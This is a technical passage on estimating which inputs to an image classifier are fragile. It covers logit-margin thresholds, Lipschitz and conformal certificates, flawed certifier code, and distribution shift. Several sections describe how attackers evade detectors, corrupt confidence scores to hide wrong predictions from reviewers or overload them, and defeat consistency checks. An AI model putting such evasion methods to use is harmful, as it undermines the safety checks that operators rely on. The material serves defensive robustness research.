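Suppose each attack takes 750 ms, the time for 50 steps of PGD in the earlier example. Attacking only the 4,227 flagged inputs takes an average of 317 ms per input across the whole stream, compared with 750 ms for attacking every input. At DI0's false-alarm rate, the average would be 652 ms, so the score would save very little time.

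Many of these attacks are unnecessary because an input with a logit margin near zero is almost certainly fragile. The operator can set a second, lower threshold, treat every input below it as fragile without attacking it, and attack only the inputs between the two thresholds. If 70% of the fragile inputs (2,450) and 2% of the robust ones (130) fall below the lower threshold, 875 fragile and about 772 robust inputs remain to be attacked.

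The last column of the table assumes that attacks stop as soon as the label flips, and that this takes 150 ms on average for a fragile input.

| Inputs attacked | Number | Average time per input, full attacks | Average time per input, with early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 750 ms | 540 ms |
| All flagged | 4,227 | 317 ms | 117 ms |
| Middle band only | 1,647 | 123 ms | 71 ms |

Using the band saves less time when attacks stop early, because the skipped inputs are the quickest to flip. The true saving would be even smaller, because the fragile inputs left in the band are harder to flip and would take longer than 150 ms.

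To get this saving, the operator accepts 130 false alarms that running an attack would probably have cleared, and goes without altered images for 2,450 fragile inputs. Those images would have shown which other label the model could be made to give each input. The 175 fragile inputs above the upper threshold go unchecked either way.

Most inputs are not delayed, but each attacked input may wait the full 750 ms, so the average delay understates how long those inputs can wait. A system with a strict deadline has to act on the flag immediately, for example by slowing a vehicle down, and run the attack afterwards to decide whether to keep the precaution.

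Clearing flags with an attack also lowers the catch rate, because a failed attack doesn't prove that an input is robust. If the live attack is weaker than the one that labeled the held-out sample and misses 5% of the 3,325 flagged fragile inputs, the system wrongly clears about 166 of them. Adding these to the original 175 misses brings the total to 341, and the catch rate falls from 95% to about 90%.

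Running an attack on flagged inputs before sending them to a human reviewer works well, especially when fragile inputs are rare. If 35% of inputs are fragile, a perfect attack would cut the number to review from 4,227 to 3,325. If 5% are fragile, it would cut the number from 1,793 to 475, taking an average of 134 ms per input without early stopping. A verifier could replace the attack where proof matters, but only on small networks and with a minute or two for each hard case.

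### Estimating robust accuracy from a few hundred attacks

Thresholds can also be used offline to estimate a model's robust accuracy without attacking the whole test set. Ngnawé and colleagues attack a small subset and consider only logit-margin thresholds that catch at least 80% of its fragile images. Among these, they choose the threshold for which the share of the subset that the model classifies correctly and that lies above the threshold is closest to the subset's measured robust accuracy. Their estimate is the share of the whole test set that meets the same two conditions. For some models, 100 attacked images were enough for a good estimate, but the method failed on DI0 and XU80.

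The 80% limit may explain much of the failure. On DI0, any threshold that catches 80% of the fragile images probably misses far fewer fragile images than the number of robust images it wrongly flags. If so, no permitted threshold can match the measured robust accuracy, and the estimate comes out too low.

A standard correction from survey statistics would avoid this. The developer measures the threshold's error on the attacked subset and adjusts the estimate for the whole test set by that amount. Suppose 55% of the whole test set is correct and above the threshold. In the attacked subset, 53% is correct and above the threshold, and 52% is correct and survives the attack. The corrected estimate is 55 + (52 − 53) = 54%. The estimate stays centred on the right value for any threshold, even if the score is bad.

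A good score makes the corrected estimate more precise. If the threshold and the attack disagree on 10% of the images, attacking 500 images gives a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. Counting the survivors among the same 500 images, without using logit margins, gives a standard error of 2.2 points, and the developer would have to attack about 1,250 images to reach 1.4.

Unlike robust accuracy, the share of fragile inputs can be measured without true labels. Ngnawé and colleagues point out that the same idea can be used to estimate how vulnerable a model is on a large unlabeled data set. An operator could attack a few hundred live inputs each week and use the share found to be fragile to update the base rate in the alarm calculation.

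### Certificates from a known Lipschitz constant

Everything so far relies on attacks, which can miss adversarial examples. If the operator knows a Lipschitz constant L for the network, the logit margin can instead prove that small changes won't flip the label, because any ℓ2 change that does must be at least as large as the margin divided by √2·L. For an ℓ∞ budget, L is measured in that norm and √2 becomes 2. The operator computes L once, after training, and each certificate then takes a single forward pass.

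A large logit margin doesn't show that an input is hard to attack unless the network's Lipschitz constant, L, is also known. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) compares two networks on the same CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, which fell to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. A network built to have L = 1 could certify a radius of about 0.24, which corresponds to a margin of 0.34. Its margin was 30 times smaller than the ResNet's, but its label was guaranteed not to change over more than three times the distance.

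Nearly every standard network has some Lipschitz constant. The easy way to bound it is to multiply together the most that each layer can stretch a change. This factor is the largest singular value of the weight matrix for a linear layer, and 1 for ReLU. On ordinary networks the product is enormous. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) reports a bound of more than 10 million for a CIFAR-10 network with standard training. With a bound that large, a margin of 10 certifies a radius of less than a millionth.

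The network therefore has to learn to keep its constant small. Leino and colleagues do this by adding one more output, which stands for "cannot certify". Let K_i bound how fast the logit of class i can change, and let j be the predicted class. The extra output is

f_⊥(x) = max_{i≠j} ( f_i(x) + (K_i + K_j) · ε )

To compute the extra output, the network takes each rival class's logit and adds the most that it could rise and the winning logit could fall if the input moved a distance ε. The extra output is the highest of these totals. If it is below the winning logit, moving the input by up to ε cannot change the label. Suppose that the logits are 4, 2 and 1, and that each can change by at most K = 3 per unit of distance. At ε = 0.25 the extra output is 2 + 6 × 0.25 = 3.5, which is below 4, so the network certifies its prediction. At ε = 0.5 the extra output is 5, so the network abstains.

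During training, "cannot certify" always counts as a wrong answer, so the network can reduce its loss only by being both correct and certifiable. This discourages needlessly steep logits. The bound on the CIFAR-10 network fell to 15.8.

On CIFAR-10, Leino and colleagues certified a correct label for 58.4% of test images at an ℓ2 budget of 36/255. Checking all 10,000 images took 0.4 s, compared with 36,845.5 s for randomized smoothing, which certified 64.2%. Making the network certifiable lowered its ordinary accuracy to 77.0%, from 85.7% with standard training. The budget, about 0.14, is less than a third of the 0.5 that RobustBench uses. PGD failed to flip 69.2% of the images, so about one image in nine was neither successfully attacked nor certified.

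Accuracy has improved since then. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) cites 78.1% as the best certified accuracy at the same budget. Transformers remain harder to certify because the standard attention layer has no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

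### When the certificate itself is wrong

A certificate can be wrong if the program that computes it has a flaw. Tobler and colleagues found three flaws in the code that accompanied the work of Leino and colleagues. To demonstrate the first, they repeatedly halved the weights of one layer of an ordinary digit classifier while doubling those of the next. This leaves the network's behaviour and its true Lipschitz constant essentially unchanged, but the code began to report tiny constants and gave the model a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an ℓ2 budget of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues then tested the certified images among the 10,000 in the test set, and for 8,682 of them they found changes within that budget that flipped the label.

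The second flaw made the code certify any input whose logits were all equal, at every budget, even though such an input lies exactly on the decision boundary. The third flaw was that rounding could reduce the constant of a network with very small weights to zero.

A subtler problem comes from the power method, the usual way of finding a matrix's largest singular value. It repeatedly multiplies a starting vector by the matrix and its transpose, and measures how much the matrix stretches the result. The estimate approaches the true value from below, so if the method stops early, L is too small and the certified radius is too large. For example, if a matrix stretches one direction by 3 and a perpendicular one by 1, and the starting vector is halfway between them, the first two estimates are 2.24 and 2.98, while the true value is 3.

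Tobler and colleagues use Gram iteration, which approaches the true value from above. It multiplies the transpose of the matrix by the matrix, takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and then takes further square roots to undo the multiplications. For the same matrix, it gives 3.16, then 3.01. Because the estimates start too high and come down, stopping early only makes the certificate more conservative.

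They wrote their certifier in Dafny, a programming language whose tools check that code meets its specification, and used exact fractions for its arithmetic. For each rival class, the certifier multiplies the stretching factors of the earlier layers by the distance between the weight vectors of the predicted class and the rival. It then checks that the predicted class's lead over the rival exceeds this product times ε.

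| Model | Budget (ℓ2) | Certified accuracy, verified code | Difference from unverified code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothes) | 0.25 | 79.54% | 0.03 points lower |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95% | 0.22 points lower |

Using verified code therefore barely lowers certified accuracy on the same model, and each certificate takes about 8 ms. The restrictions on the model are a much larger drawback. The certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks without constant terms, and the CIFAR-10 network of this kind reached only 57.7% ordinary accuracy. Computing its Lipschitz bounds took hours. Tobler and colleagues also acknowledge that some floating-point problems remain.

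### A threshold from unlabeled data

Kalita and Singh use a rule to declare images safe from six mild changes, including a 2-degree rotation and a 10% increase in brightness. The rule works on an existing network and needs neither a Lipschitz constant nor labels.

The rule's guarantee depends on their inequality for label flips, which has a short proof. Let y be the predicted class, γ the logit margin, and Δ the list of changes in the logits when the image changes.

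**If the label flips, then γ ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖₂.** Before the change, y led every other class by at least γ. After the flip, it no longer leads some class j, so Δ_j − Δ_y ≥ γ. The left side is at most |Δ_j| + |Δ_y|. For any two numbers a and b, (a + b)² ≤ 2(a² + b²), because 2(a² + b²) − (a + b)² = (a − b)² ≥ 0. So |Δ_j| + |Δ_y| ≤ √2 · √(Δ_j² + Δ_y²). Since Δ_j² and Δ_y² are two of the terms in ‖Δ‖₂², the right side is at most √2 · ‖Δ‖₂.

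To set the threshold, the operator applies all six changes to each of n calibration images and records R, which is √2 times the largest movement of the logits for that image. For a permitted failure rate β, the threshold q is the m-th smallest of the n values of R, where m is (n + 1)(1 − β) rounded up. With 1,000 images and β = 5%, q is the 951st smallest. The operator then certifies any new image whose logit margin is above q.

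If a certified image flips under one of the changes, the inequality gives q < γ ≤ R, so the image's R must be above q. If the new image is exchangeable with the calibration images, meaning that their order carries no information, its R is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the combined ranking. Only the top 50 places put it above q, so the probability that an image is certified and still flips is at most 50/1,001, or just under 5%. Statisticians call this approach conformal prediction.

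Kalita and Singh tested the rule in 84 runs, using pretrained networks with a newly trained last layer on four data sets.

| Permitted rate β | Images certified | Certified and flipped, average | Certified and flipped, worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.6% | 0.00% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 23.2% | 0.02% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 29.5% | 0.05% | 0.5% |

The observed rates are far below the limits, partly because the guarantee caps the number of certified images that flip as a share of all images. At β = 5%, with 23.2% of images certified, more than a fifth of the certified images could flip without violating the guarantee. On CIFAR-10, the convolutional networks certified only 1.2% of images at that setting, so the limit would have held even if every certified image had flipped. At the other extreme, transformers certified 63.5% of the images in STL-10, a set of larger photographs.

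The rule is also stricter than necessary, because ‖Δ‖₂ includes changes in logits that don't affect whether the prediction flips. The proof still works if R is the largest amount by which any rival class's logit gains on the predicted class's. This is never larger than the original R, so the threshold would be the same or lower and the rule would certify at least as many images. Kalita and Singh did not test this version.

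None of this protects against a deliberate attack, which can move the logits much further than the six mild changes do. An operator could attack each calibration image and use the resulting logit movements for R. The limit would then cover that attack, but a stronger one could still flip certified images more often than β allows.

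## Attackers, changed data and other conditions that make the score unreliable

The thresholds and alarm rates so far come from unaltered images much like those in the test set. Once the model is deployed, an attacker may already have changed an input, the data may drift from the test set, and developers may update the model.

### Inputs that an attacker has already changed

Ngnawé and colleagues measured input margins by finding, for each test image, the closest altered image with a different label. They then computed the logit margins of these altered images and compared them with the threshold that catches 95% of fragile clean images on the same model.

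| Model | Logit margin that 99% of the altered images fall below | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| MD0 | 0.06 | 11.04 |
| MR0 | 0.04 | 8.35 |
| CU80 | 1.32 | 2.02 |

All three thresholds would flag at least 99% of the altered images. The CU80 threshold can be lowered only slightly before that stops being true, and an operator who lowered it to 1.2 to reduce false alarms would miss more than 1% of those images. Ngnawé and colleagues give no figures for DI0 and XU80, the two models on which the logit margin fails.

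This attack is an easy test for the score because it searches for the nearest image with a different label, so it stops just past the decision boundary, where the two largest logits are almost equal. An attacker who wants the system to accept a wrong label has no reason to stop there.

Suppose an image is 2/255 from the boundary and the attacker's budget is 8/255. The attacker can move the image 6/255 past the boundary into the wrong class. If the logit gap changes by 0.5 for every 1/255 on both sides of the boundary, the right threshold for this budget is 4 and the altered image has a margin of 3, so the system flags it. If the gap grows twice as fast on the far side, the altered image has a margin of 6 and passes. Ngnawé and colleagues leave such specially crafted inputs to future research.

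An exact measure of distance to the decision boundary would still flag the altered image, because the original lies within ε of it and the model gives the original a different label. To evade a score based on the logit margin, the attacker has to find an input whose margin is large for its distance to the boundary. The published correlations come from unaltered images, so they don't show how often an attacker can find such an input.

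An operator can measure how many attacks the system would miss by attacking held-out images and continuing after the label flips, to make the wrong label's lead as large as possible. The missed attacks are the successful ones that end above the threshold.

Kalita and Singh ran a similar test on 14 ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 networks. They used ten steps of PGD, which keeps raising the loss after the predicted label has changed. The table gives the AUROC for telling attacked images from clean ones. The Mahalanobis score measures how far an image's features are from those typical of each class.

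| Score | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Energy score | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Mahalanobis score | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Consistency under six mild changes | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Movement of the features under the same changes | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

At a budget of 8/255, the attacked image had higher confidence than the clean one in 98% of pairs. An operator who flagged low confidence would mostly accept the attacked images and send clean ones for review. Flagging unusually high confidence would have worked at 8/255, but an attacker could avoid that rule by stopping the attack earlier. The logit margin did worse than the consistency score in all 42 runs at every budget.

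Blurring and similar mild changes help because they can partly undo an attack. The consistency score did worse at larger attack budgets, perhaps because the attack had moved the images too far past the decision boundary for a mild change to bring them back.

Nearly every clean image is fragile on networks like these, so the experiment tested whether a score can detect tampering, not whether it can rank images by fragility. Kalita and Singh did not repeat the experiment on adversarially trained models, whose logits usually change more slowly and where an attacker may gain less margin from the same budget.

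Kalita and Singh also tested an attacker who knew of the consistency check and tried to keep the altered image stable. At 4/255, an attacker who weighted stability heavily reduced the check's AUROC from 0.81 to 0.09. But only 6% of those attacks changed the label, compared with 98% when the attacker ignored the check, so the 0.09 comes mostly from failed attacks. A lighter weight was worse for the operator, because 70% of attacks succeeded and the AUROC was only 0.67. They tried one form of this attack and warn that stronger ones may do better.

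### Attacks that change confidence but not the label

An attacker can also corrupt a score without changing any predicted label. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) describes an attack that alters images so that a network becomes less confident in its correct predictions and more confident in its wrong ones. If a change would flip the label, the attack halves the change and tries again.

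The area under the risk-coverage curve measures the damage. It is the error rate among accepted predictions, averaged over every possible cut-off, when a system accepts its most confident predictions first. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, changes of at most 0.005 per pixel value, or about 1.3/255, raised this average from 7.0% to 55.5%, while accuracy stayed at 76.01%. Ranking the predictions at random would have given about 24%, the network's overall error rate, so ranking by confidence had become much worse than ranking at random.

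The attacker needs the true labels, or another accurate model to supply them. Access to the network helps but isn't essential. When Galil and El-Yaniv built the changes from ten other ResNet-50 networks, the average reached 43.7%. On four networks with different architectures, the same approach gave 18.5% to 23.7%, all slightly better than a random ranking.

These attacks can also affect fragility scores, because confidence and the logit margin come from the same logits. As in Chen and colleagues' analysis of rejection, an attacker can push a robust image close enough to the boundary that even a perfect score flags it. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues point out in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) that an attacker could use such changes to give the people who review uncertain cases more than they can handle. A sudden rise in flags without a matching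 change in the mix of predicted labels would suggest this kind of attack, and the operator could check whether the extra flags come from a few senders.

An attacker who raises an input's score can keep a wrong prediction away from reviewers. Reviewers then find fewer errors among flagged inputs, while more errors go through unflagged. Only reviewing a random sample of unflagged inputs would show this directly.

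Researchers disagree about whether adversarial training helps. Galil and El-Yaniv found little protection, but they tested only one network, an EfficientNet trained with AdvProp. That method uses adversarial examples mainly to improve ordinary accuracy. With input changes of size 0.0005, the AdvProp version had an average error rate of 14.5% among accepted predictions, about half the ordinary version's 29.2%. At 0.005, the two versions were about equally bad.

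Ledda and colleagues tested several RobustBench models on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and reached the opposite conclusion. They measured the range of uncertainty values that an attacker can produce within a budget, and argue that adversarial training narrows this range. Their result is more relevant here because their models are closer to the ones on which the logit margin works. But a narrower range can still include the threshold, and other attacks on confidence have worked against adversarially trained models.

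Networks designed to estimate their own uncertainty are vulnerable too. *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (2020) tested Dirichlet-based models, which output a distribution over possible class probabilities. On handwritten digits, the four models' certainty scores identified correct predictions with an AUPR of at least 99.6% before the attack and between 0.1% and 31.7% under the strongest PGD attack. The attack also reduces the share of correct predictions, which lowers the chance level of AUPR, so only part of the drop comes from worse certainty scores.

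### Why reliable detection is hard

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting an attacked image and labeling it correctly are equivalent tasks if computing time is unlimited and the size of the change an attacker may make can differ by a factor of two between them.

In the proof, a detector is a classifier that can also reject an input. It is robust on an image at budget ε if it labels the clean image correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every altered version within ε.

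**A detector robust at ε can be turned into a classifier robust at ε/2.** Suppose an attacker has changed an image by at most ε/2. If the detector accepts the altered image, the classifier returns the detector's label. If not, the classifier searches within ε/2 of the altered image for any image that the detector accepts, and returns that image's label. The search must succeed, because the clean image is within range and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is within ε of the clean one, so the detector must have labeled it correctly.

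**A robust classifier at ε/2 gives a robust detector at ε.** The detector rejects every input whose label would flip under some change of size at most ε/2. Suppose an attacker moves a clean image by at most ε and the detector accepts the result with a wrong label. Then the classifier gives that wrong label to every point within ε/2 of the altered image, including the midpoint between the two images. The midpoint is also within ε/2 of the clean image, so the classifier wasn't robust there at ε/2.

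The second construction is an exact fragility check at half the attacker's budget. If a model labels an image correctly and is robust on it at 4/255, the check rejects every altered version within 8/255 that the model mislabels. But it also rejects every clean image that is fragile at 4/255. Nobody can run the exact check quickly on a large network, and the logit margin could replace it only if it ranked altered images as well as it ranks clean ones.

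Tramèr uses the first construction to judge whether a detector's results are believable. The calculation subtracts the error rate on clean images, the share of clean images flagged and the share of attacks missed from 100%. If each of the three is 5% for CIFAR-10 attacks at 8/255, the remaining 85% implies a classifier with 85% robust accuracy at 4/255. The best comparable classifier Tramèr had found reached 79%, so the detector was probably tested against a weak attack.

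The results reported for 12 of 14 published detectors implied that classifiers far more robust than any known at the time were possible. The developers of one detector reported 75% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 2.9. This implies that a classifier without a detector could reach 75% at half that budget, 1.45, where the best classifier had 30%. Most of the developers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks that took no account of the detector.

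The construction is infeasible for a deep network because it searches for an accepted image every time the detector rejects one. A good detector might therefore exist without a matching practical classifier. Tramèr replies that nobody knows how to use extra computing time to increase robustness, and that lack of training data seems to limit robustness more. Certified results support the factor of two. The best certified detector had 37% robust accuracy at 8/255, and the best certified classifier had 39% at 4/255.

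### Data that differ from the test set

A deployed model may receive photographs that are noisier, darker or more blurred than those in its test set. Kalita and Singh tested their 14 CIFAR-10 networks on images with 19 kinds of corruption. On noisy images, the networks' average confidence was 38 percentage points higher than their accuracy. The logit margin had an AUROC of 0.753 for spotting wrong predictions on these images, while a score based only on how the prediction changed when the image was blurred reached 0.878.

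That advantage was hard to use in practice. Adding the consistency measures to a combined score trained on the other kinds of corruption improved its results on noise by only 0.002. Adding them helped substantially only when the training data included other kinds of noise, so an operator would need labeled examples of a similar change.

They didn't measure distances to the boundary on corrupted images, so it is unknown whether the logit margin still ranks those images by fragility. Inflated confidence is a concern because if corruption raised the logit margins of fragile images, a threshold set on clean images would flag too few of them.

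The logit margin can help detect that the data have changed, even if it ranks corrupted images badly. Kalita and Singh set alarm thresholds on some kinds of corruption and tested them on others. Balanced accuracy was 0.94 for confidence, 0.91 for the logit margin and 0.72 for the consistency score. This measure is the average of the share of changed data that triggers the alarm and the share of unchanged data that doesn't. An operator can therefore track the average confidence or logit margin over time and repeat the full test when it changes.

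The mix of classes can change even if individual images look the same. Kalita and Singh studied this with OCTMNIST, a set of retinal scans. Drusen (deposits under the retina) appeared in 8% of the training scans but 25% of the test scans. A ResNet-18 with a newly trained last layer recognised only 12% of the drusen scans. Its wrong predictions on those scans were as stable under mild changes as its other predictions.

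One correction for changed class shares adds to each class's logit the logarithm of its new share divided by its old share. Across 33 runs, this raised the share of drusen scans recognised from 14% to 53%. But it also moves the decision boundaries. Normal scans fell from 47.2% of the data to 25%, and the correction shifts the gap between the drusen and normal logits by 1.77. That shift is larger than the 95% threshold of 1.20 on the CIFAR-10 model AD10. After such a correction, an operator has to measure the input margins again and choose a new threshold.

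### Retrained and compressed models

Any update to the model's weights can change both its decision boundaries and the scores. If the update only rescales the logits, a new threshold is enough, but retraining can also change how the scores rank the inputs. A sudden change in the share of flagged inputs after an update is a warning, but the ranking can also get worse without changing that share. Running the earlier five-step test on the new version would catch both problems.

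Developers often compress a model to make it faster, for example by storing its weights with fewer bits. Ngnawé and colleagues did not test compressed models. If compression changes each logit by at most 0.1, it changes each logit margin by at most 0.2, so two inputs can swap places in the ranking only if their margins differed by less than 0.4. A change this large would matter on AD10, where the threshold is low, but very little on MD0. A developer can measure the largest logit change by running both versions of the model on the same images.

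Compression shifts the model's boundaries slightly, so an input's distance to the boundary can change substantially even when its logits barely change. The developer therefore has to attack the compressed model itself. If compression also rounds the values passed between layers, it can mask the gradients and make the model look robust. To check for this, the developer can create altered images by attacking the original model and see whether they also change the compressed model's labels.

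### Differences between classes

On a weakly consistent model, ranking quality varies widely between classes, so an average τ can hide classes where the score carries little information.

One threshold may not suit every class, even if the score ranks the inputs within each class perfectly. Suppose the logit margin rises by 0.5 for every 1/255 of distance from the decision boundary in class A, and by 0.25 in class B. At a budget of 8/255, the right threshold is 4 for A and 2 for B. Using 2 for both misses every image in class A that is between 4/255 and 8/255 from the boundary. Using 4 for both flags robust images in class B that are between 8/255 and 16/255 from the boundary.

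A separate threshold for each predicted label would solve this, but it requires more data. A sample of 500 CIFAR-10 images has about 50 per class. If 35% are fragile, each threshold would depend on about 18 fragile images, too few to estimate a 95% catch rate precisely.

Grouping by predicted label can also hide a class that the model rarely predicts. Kalita and Singh trained a classifier after removing 98% of the bird and cat images from its CIFAR-10 training data. It classified birds and cats correctly only 9% of the time, but its predictions for them stayed the same under mild changes 82% of the time. Grouping by predicted label would put most of those images under other classes. An operator needs true labels for at least a small random sample to find the problem.

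### Attacking a random sample at intervals

Most of these failures can occur without any obvious sign in the scores. An operator who regularly attacks a random sample of live inputs to update the base rate can use the same attacks to detect these failures. The sample must include unflagged inputs, because attacking only flagged ones can reveal false alarms but not misses.

In the earlier example with RE80's false-alarm rate and 35% of inputs fragile, about 3% of unflagged inputs and 79% of flagged ones are fragile. If the operator attacks 500 of each, about 15 of the unflagged and 393 of the flagged inputs should change label. The unflagged count would usually vary by chance between 8 and 23.

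Suppose that 30 unflagged inputs change label instead. If the number of flagged inputs that change label has also risen, fragile inputs have probably become more common. If that number has fallen, the score is probably ranking inputs less well, and the operator should run the full test again. Attacking all 1,000 inputs would take about 20 minutes at the speed Croce and Hein reported for FAB with ten restarts.

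The sample shows how the score performs on ordinary traffic, but it may contain no attacked inputs, so the operator should also repeat the test with high-margin attacks on held-out images after each update. If attacks suddenly succeed less often on a new model, the operator should suspect a problem with the attack's gradients before concluding that the model is more robust.

### Changes that a norm doesn't measure

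Some attacks on images don't fit a budget in ℓ∞ or ℓ2. A sticker on a road sign changes a small area completely, so a model can mislabel an image that is robust to changes of 8/255 everywhere. Tramèr's theorem doesn't cover these attacks because their size is usually measured by the number of neighbouring pixels changed, which is not a true distance. An operator would have to test the logit margin against sticker attacks separately.

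Text is harder to score than images. A pixel value can change by as little as 1/255, but a sentence can change only by whole characters or words, and a single edit can reverse its meaning. Adding "not" to "the film was good" should change the label, while correcting a spelling mistake should not. A tester therefore needs a list of edits that preserve meaning, and the input margin becomes the smallest number of these edits that changes the model's label. Many sentences would tie at one or two edits, so a score would have fewer differences in rank to reproduce. A tester could instead make arbitrarily small changes to the numerical vectors that represent words, but the result may not correspond to any sentence an attacker could write.

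*FragileFlow* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies fragile predictions in foundation models, which are large models that developers adapt to many tasks. It uses multiple-choice questions, in which a language model scores each possible answer. Its option margin is the score of the correct answer minus the highest score of any wrong one. A small positive margin means the model is right but a wrong answer scored almost as high.

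FragileFlow is a method for training a model, not for scoring inputs to a deployed one. It measures how much probability shifts from each correct option to each wrong one after a change to the question, giving most weight to questions with small or negative margins. It then penalises repeated shifts towards the same wrong options.

Li and colleagues tested three language models, with about 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on two sets of questions. They changed the questions by adding typing errors, inserting distracting text or rewriting the format. In all 18 comparisons with existing training methods, the penalty reduced the movement of probability that it targets. Accuracy on the worst-performing answer option rose in 16 of the comparisons, and the average gain across all 18 was 2.7 percentage points. Many of the individual gains were smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

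These results don't show whether a small option margin identifies fragile questions. Li and colleagues call a margin small if it falls below the 25th percentile on altered validation questions, so about a quarter of those questions qualify however robust the model is. They don't report whether the model changes its answers to small-margin questions more often than to the rest. To test this, they could rank the unaltered questions by the predicted answer's lead and compute the AUROC for predicting which answers change.

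Li and colleagues also used adversarial training to adapt CLIP, a model that matches images with text. On photographs of pets, attacks at a strength of only 1/255 reduced its accuracy from 89.5% to 20.3%, so at least 69% of the images were correctly labeled but fragile. With so few robust images, a fragility score would be little better than flagging every image. On Caltech101, a set of photographs of everyday objects, accuracy fell from 95.0% to 64.6%. That leaves enough robust and fragile images for a useful test, but the researchers did not score individual images.

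A language model that writes its own answer doesn't choose from a fixed list of answers. It has a logit gap at each word, but a small gap between "big" and "large" rarely matters, while one between "safe" and "unsafe" might. A tester would first have to decide which differences in wording count as a different answer. Li and colleagues leave generated text to future work.
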